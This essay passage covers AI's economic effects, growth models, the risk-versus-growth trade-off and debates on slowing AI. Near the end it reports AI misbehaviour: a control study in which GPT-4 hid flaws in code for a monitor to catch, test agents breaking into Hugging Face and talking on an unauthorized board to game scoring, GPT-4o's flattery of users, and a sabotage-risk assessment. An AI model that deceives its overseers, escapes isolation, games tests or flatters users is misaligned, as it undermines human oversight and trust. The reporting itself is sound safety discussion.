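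He has been right about growth so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that data centre construction and equipment had raised American GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Investment in data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imported equipment made up about 1 point of that. These figures measure extra spending, not extra productivity. Furman believes AI has also begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs of this "debatable and not large".

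Other economists disagree about those signs. According to Fortune (2026), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson sees a productivity revival and has found a small group of heavy AI users who finish in hours what used to take weeks, though he said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread, and most firms still use the technology lightly or not at all. Frey cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. On that measure, output per hour had grown by just 0.2% in a year. Brynjolfsson's heavy users may show what is coming, but they are too few to have moved the national figures much.

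AI has also competed with the physical industries for money, an effect Dourado didn't mention. Data centres and their equipment now take about $840 billion a year. Furman finds that the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which hurts housing. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13%, and spending on factories fell by 22%. Furman doesn't say how much of that fall AI caused. McCluskey was right that demand for computing would soar, but because so much of the equipment comes from abroad, that demand has not yet sped up American growth much.

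The layoffs that Dourado was waiting for have not happened on a large scale. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, nevertheless found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is consistent with firms needing fewer beginners but keeping their existing staff.

The best evidence for his suspicion about padding comes from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what is worth building, test it and find people who want it.

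Dourado was less accurate about what the models would be able to do. In his essay, he doubted that a system trained to predict "the average next token", meaning the next piece of text, could produce something far above average. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. Dourado also wrote that LLMs couldn't sort their good work from their bad. A proof-checking program can do much of this sorting in mathematics, but no program can do it for a novel.

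These proofs don't contradict what he said about the physical industries, since mathematics doesn't need planning permission. But they weaken the comparison with the web, which helped researchers find and share results but didn't prove theorems. If AI can do the work of thousands of researchers, it could offset the long decline in research productivity that Bloom, Jones and their colleagues measured. The results would still have to go through clinical trials and get permits before they raised living standards.

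The prediction of complacency looks wrong so far. AI needs a lot of electricity, and companies that want to build data centres have become a powerful lobby for faster permits. On the same day as the order about woke AI, Trump signed another to speed up federal approval of large data centres and the power lines that serve them.

### Dourado, Smith and the growth still to come

Dourado's emphasis has changed more than his views. In 2024 he told Lindsey that health was AI's biggest opportunity, since LLMs could answer patients' questions and take over doctors' paperwork. He was less hopeful about drugs, because researchers already have plenty of candidate molecules. He also doubted that the United States would use AI doctors even if it had them. It had allowed video appointments across state lines during the pandemic and then restricted them again, which he blamed on doctors protecting their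 wages. By August 2025 he was head of strategic investments at the Astera Institute, a foundation that funds science and technology, and the topics listed for Metacast's *Reviving Forgotten Technologies* (2025) included why AI might not automatically solve the productivity problem.

The economist Noah Smith, who had talked to Jarvis about abundance, argued in a 2024 essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, that people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better than them at everything. Computing power is limited, so its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other tasks to people. The argument fails if there is enough computing power for every task, or if data centres bid up the price of the energy and land that people need. In Torenberg, Smith and Patel's *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy* (2025), Smith and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel debated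 whether AI would replace workers or make them more productive, and whether a basic income or a public investment fund could share out the gains.

Economists' forecasts for the next few years differ widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, sets out three scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the most extreme, it does almost half of today's mental work, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five people in mental occupations is unemployed. Unlike the simple formula above, the paper's model includes the effect of AI speeding up innovation.

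In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are improving very rapidly but still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable guess. At 4.5% a year, an economy doubles in about sixteen years, which would end the Great Stagnation. Jarvis would then have a much stronger economic reason not to slow AI down than he had in 2023, but the systems would also be far more powerful than the ones he was judging.

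## Guests who wanted progress and took AI risk seriously

Holden Karnofsky, who came on *Narratives* in May 2022, thought AI could end the slowdown in growth, and that this was a large part of what made it dangerous. Jarvis would later set these two beliefs against each other. According to *Narratives*, Karnofsky talked with Jarvis and Jarvis's friend Craig Fratrik about AI, philanthropy and why the range of possible futures is much wider than people presume.

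### Growth that can't go on

Karnofsky had made his argument elsewhere the summer before, in *This Can't Go On*, an essay on his blog, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast. Most people alive today have seen the world economy grow by a few per cent a year all their lives, and think of that as normal. Karnofsky asked what would happen if growth of 2% a year simply carried on for another 8,200 years:

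1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

He estimated that our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so after 8,200 years, which is less time than people have been farming, each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

Economic value can grow without using more atoms, since a better medicine may need no more material than a worse one. But it is hard to imagine getting several world economies' worth of value out of a single atom. Slower growth only postpones the problem, because at 1% a year the economy would still reach the same size in about 16,000 years.

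The sum shows that growth like today's has to end, but not when or how. Growth could fade gently over thousands of years, civilization could collapse, or growth could first speed up and hit the limits much sooner. Karnofsky took the last possibility seriously because growth has sped up before. For most of history it was far below 1% a year. More people had more ideas, the ideas produced more food, and the food fed more people. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could do research would restore it, because a society could spend its extra wealth on more researchers. In January 2023, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky*, he said that AI will more likely than not be able to do all the key research tasks this century.

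Would the loop really run away? A simple model gives a condition. Let *A* be the level of technology and *R* the amount of research, and suppose that ideas get harder to find as technology advances:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R* / *A*^β

Here *c* is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The American figures that Bloom, Jones and their colleagues collected imply a β of roughly 3. Suppose a country always spends the same share of its output on research. Suppose also that a share *s* of the inputs to production is things it can build more of, such as machines and AI systems, while the rest, such as land and human workers, is fixed. Growth then keeps accelerating if

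*s* > 1 − 1/β

With β at 3, the threshold is two thirds. Machines and buildings earn only about a third of income today, so growth needs ever more human researchers. If AI and robots took over most human work, *s* could pass two thirds, and growth would speed up until something else ran short.

The economist Noah Smith doubts that this is about to happen. In Empiricrafting's *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, he asked why real interest rates haven't soared if a machine that would make the economy grow 20% a year is nearly here. People who expect to be much richer should be borrowing now. He expects land use and energy to hold growth back, which in the model means *s* stays too low.

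Smith's point about interest rates also counts against people who expect extinction. Anyone who, like the blogger Jarvis met in Berkeley, expects the world to end soon has little reason to save, and less saving should push rates up too. But interest rates only measure what investors believe, and investors have been badly wrong before.

The research loop also worried Karnofsky. A society that went through a century's worth of inventions in a few years would have little time to test them or write laws for them. AI systems would do most of the work, and they might pursue aims that nobody intended. In another essay, from November 2021, he compared the world to a ship. People in progress studies mostly want to row faster, and he wanted more people to think about steering.

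### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, the economist behind the weak-links argument, studied this trade-off in a 2023 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. A much simpler version of his calculation is enough to compare stagnation with extinction.

Suppose AI would multiply everyone's consumption by some factor, but might first kill everybody, with probability *p*. From the extra pay that people demand for dangerous work, economists estimate that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. The gamble is worth taking if

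*p* < gain / (6 + gain)

where "gain" is the extra well-being that comes from being richer, measured in the same units. How large the gain is depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who already have plenty. Economists describe this with a number γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of well-being, and when it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

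| | Consumption doubles | Consumption grows 45-fold | Consumption grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 10% | 39% | 100% |
| γ = 2 | 8% | 14% | 14% |
| γ = 3 | 6% | 8% | 8% |

Each figure is the highest risk of extinction that a person with those preferences should accept. Growth of 10% a year for forty years would make people about 45 times richer.

Fifty years of growth at 0.5% instead of 2% would leave a country roughly half as rich as it would have been. To double its income and make up the difference, people with these preferences would accept at most a 6% to 10% chance of extinction. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. The two estimates are close, and both are too uncertain to settle whether the risk is worth taking.

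The table counts only people alive today, so anybody who cares about future generations should accept less risk. But Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI would also help them live longer. The real choice is usually between having AI now and having it later, rather than never. A five-year delay loses five years of the benefits, which is much smaller than the loss used in the table.

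### Slowing one technology

Grace wants that delay. In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), published two months before her episode of *Narratives*, she explained that researchers at AI Impacts break a large question about AI into smaller ones until they reach one they can answer, such as whether fairly good cotton gins existed just before Eli Whitney's. The cotton gin question matters for AI because, if inventions usually improve gradually, people are more likely to get some warning before AI becomes dangerous. On *Narratives* she discussed existential risk, AI safety and the state of the world with Jarvis and Quinn Lewandowski, another regular on the show.

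She made her best-known argument for delay in a December 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She had noticed that people who thought AI might kill everyone were trying to make it safe, or to build it first, but rarely discussed building it more slowly. The essay also answers the charge of Luddism that Jarvis would make two months later. Grace wrote that a person can love technology and still reject a particular piece of it, just as people can refuse radioactive toothpaste without being called Luddites.

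That October, Grace had published a list of weak points in the usual case for AI risk, questioning, for example, whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals consistently. Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* covers both essays. She still believes the danger is real. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (2026) recommended a journalist's podcast version of her argument.

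Many people reply that slowing AI is impossible because companies and countries are in a race. Karnofsky, who had by then joined the AI developer Anthropic, made a version of this point in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, arguing that if one company slows down, its rivals gain. His job gives him a stake in the question, but he is right about a company acting alone.

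Grace questioned whether AI development is a race. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building weapons whatever the other side does. If unsafe AI would kill the winner as well, each side does better by going slowly, provided that the other side does too. She compared this to a crowd standing on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. They could all reach it by walking carefully, but one person who runs could drown everybody. An agreement is therefore possible but difficult, because each side must be able to check that the other is going slowly. Both sides must also believe in the danger, and a government that agrees with Jarvis about it will not slow down.

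If Karnofsky is right that AI could restart growth, a pause would delay new medicines and materials along with the danger. One answer is to restrict only the training of more powerful models and let people keep using the ones they have. An open letter in March 2023 took this approach, asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best.

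Emad Mostaque signed it, although he was known for giving AI away. He was the founder and chief executive of Stability AI, which had just released Stable Diffusion when he came on the show. *Emad Mostaque* (Jarvis, 2022), co-hosted by Lars Doucet, lists AI ethics and alignment among its topics. Its notes call Stable Diffusion a language model, but it generates images. In Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, he said society has to decide what should be "open and a public good", and that private companies probably shouldn't run the tools that let anyone create or learn. These views were compatible because he wanted people to share today's AI widely and to be careful about building the next kind. The difficulty is that a developer who misjudges which kind a model is can't recall it once people have downloaded it.

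### How caution hardens

To show that people can slow a technology, Grace lists cases where they did, including human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and a good deal of medical research. American regulators, for example, kept vaccines against strep A out of human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection kills about half a million people a year. The cases support her claim, but the progress movement complains about many of them. If people slow AI the way they slowed nuclear power, they may never speed it up again.

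Jason Crawford explained how this can happen in a 2021 review of Jack Devanney's book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*. American rules tell operators to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". No dose is low enough under that standard, and regulators can call a precaution reasonable as long as nuclear power can still compete on price. When a plant becomes cheaper to build, there is more money for precautions, so nuclear electricity never becomes much cheaper than electricity from coal or gas, even if nobody wants that.

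A rule that AI must be as safe as possible could do the same. The officials in charge would also have the usual incentive to be cautious, because people would blame them for approving a model that does harm but not for a cure that arrives ten years late.

A better law would specify in advance which models need approval and which tests they must pass, and would lapse after a few years unless legislators renewed it. They might renew it out of habit, or make it stricter after every scare. But a government can probably single out one technology to slow down, since it has already done the same to speed one up. Dourado told Jarvis that Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID vaccines, was an exception to the country's complacency.

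The worry about over-regulation is a good reason to write narrow rules but a weaker reason to have none, because a bad law can be repealed, even if it takes fifty years.

### Safety as a kind of progress

In a 2022 essay, *Towards a philosophy of safety*, Crawford argued that safety is part of progress, and he doesn't accept that anyone has to trade one for the other. People in rich countries are much less likely than their ancestors to die from fire, infected water or accidents at work, and engineers and scientists did much of the work that made them safer.

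He calls his attitude "solutionism", meaning that he admits a problem is serious and then tries hard to solve it, rather than telling people not to worry. His example is William Crookes, a British chemist who warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat because farmers were using up the natural supply of nitrogen fertilizer. Crookes asked chemists to find a way to make it from the air, and within about fifteen years they were doing so in a factory.

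Crawford later developed these ideas in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book he published in instalments. He argues that technology is good because of what it does for people, not for its own sake. That separates him from effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. In Lux Capital's *Jason Crawford on the Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, he compares the progress movement with effective accelerationism and with effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. In *Industrial literacy and the fate of American progress*, also from Lux Capital, he discussed why both technocrats and reactionaries can be wrong about managing technological change.

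Alec Stapp tries to turn a similar view into policy at the Institute for Progress. In Then Do Better's *Alec Stapp*, an interview from February 2022, a few weeks after his *Narratives* episode, he discussed stagnation and biosecurity (protecting people from natural and man-made diseases). The host also asked him whether "rogue AI" was overrated or underrated, along with carbon taxes and planning laws. Biosecurity is the best case for combining progress and safety. A country that can design and make a vaccine within a few months has better medicine in normal times and is safer in a pandemic. The institute later proposed a similar combination for AI, in which companies would get faster permits for data centres if they met strict security standards.

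People mostly learned safety from accidents. Engineers improved boilers after boilers exploded, and airlines still learn from every crash. But nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Crawford answers that people have become better at anticipating danger. Biologists, for example, paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s before anyone had been hurt. Luckily, the experiments turned out to be fairly safe, but that meant nobody found out how well the precautions would have worked.

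Markets won't necessarily pay for this foresight either. Passengers will pay for a safe airline because they benefit themselves. But a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) argues that markets and governments both tend to spend too little on preventing extinction, since most of the benefit goes to other countries and to people who haven't been born. When companies do pay for safety research, it often makes AI more useful and easier to sell, which speeds up the race.

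Buck Shlegeris works on AI control, a method that doesn't depend on solving alignment first. He was chief technology officer of Redwood Research when he came on the show for *AI Safety with Buck Shlegeris*, and Jarvis listed the episode's topics as AI safety, effective altruism, careers and how to seek out criticism. In a paper published in late 2023, Shlegeris and his colleagues assumed that a model might be working against its users and looked for ways to use it anyway. They told GPT-4 to solve programming problems and hide flaws in some of its answers. A weaker, trusted model checked the answers with a little help from people, and caught most of the flaws without losing much of the useful work. AI control suits the progress movement because it would let people benefit from powerful AI sooner, but it becomes harder as the gap between the strong model and the trusted one grows.

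Jeremy Hadfield's episode, number 140, covered both existential risk and degrowth, the idea that rich countries should deliberately produce and consume less. Some ecological economists now apply that idea to AI. They argue that an economy built on growth will push companies to develop AI recklessly, and that both companies and AI systems should aim for enough instead of the maximum.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a reason to think the opposite in his 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Growth*. As people get richer, they gain less from buying another television and value staying alive more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. If growth stops in a world with nuclear weapons, the weapons remain and people never become rich enough to want to spend much on protection. The argument works only if spending on safety reduces danger faster than new technology creates it,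 and nobody knows whether that is true of AI.

### The "imaginary" problem since 2023

In February 2023, Jarvis called the alignment problem "somewhat more imaginary" than stagnation. At the time, the people who worried about alignment mostly had arguments and small experiments to support their concern, but they can now point to incidents.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

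This is misalignment in the plain sense of the word, because the models reached their goals in ways their makers hadn't intended. Cheating on a test is very far from trying to take over the world, and neither model did any damage. But alignment researchers have long argued that an AI system can be dangerous without malice, simply by pursuing an ordinary goal in ways that people would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

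Millions of people encountered a milder fault in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. It had released the update anyway because the other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

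OpenAI, a leading AI company, quickly withdrew a faulty product and published an account of its mistake. Crawford could fairly call that progress in safety, but it is the old kind, in which people learn from an accident. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before the release, and tests can only catch the problems they measure. A model that is good at deceiving people might also deceive its testers.

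Anthropic tried to estimate the risk of catastrophe directly in a 2025 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the people using it. It judged the risk very low but not negligible. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent, dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed. METR reviewed the report that October and agreed with the conclusion, but not with every part of the argument.

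That supports Jarvis's view for the models of 2025, and even more strongly for those of 2023. But the models of late 2026 are far more capable than Claude Opus 4. An AI that could do the research and physical work needed to end the Great Stagnation would have to be more capable still, and its developer could no longer rely on it being too weak to do catastrophic harm.
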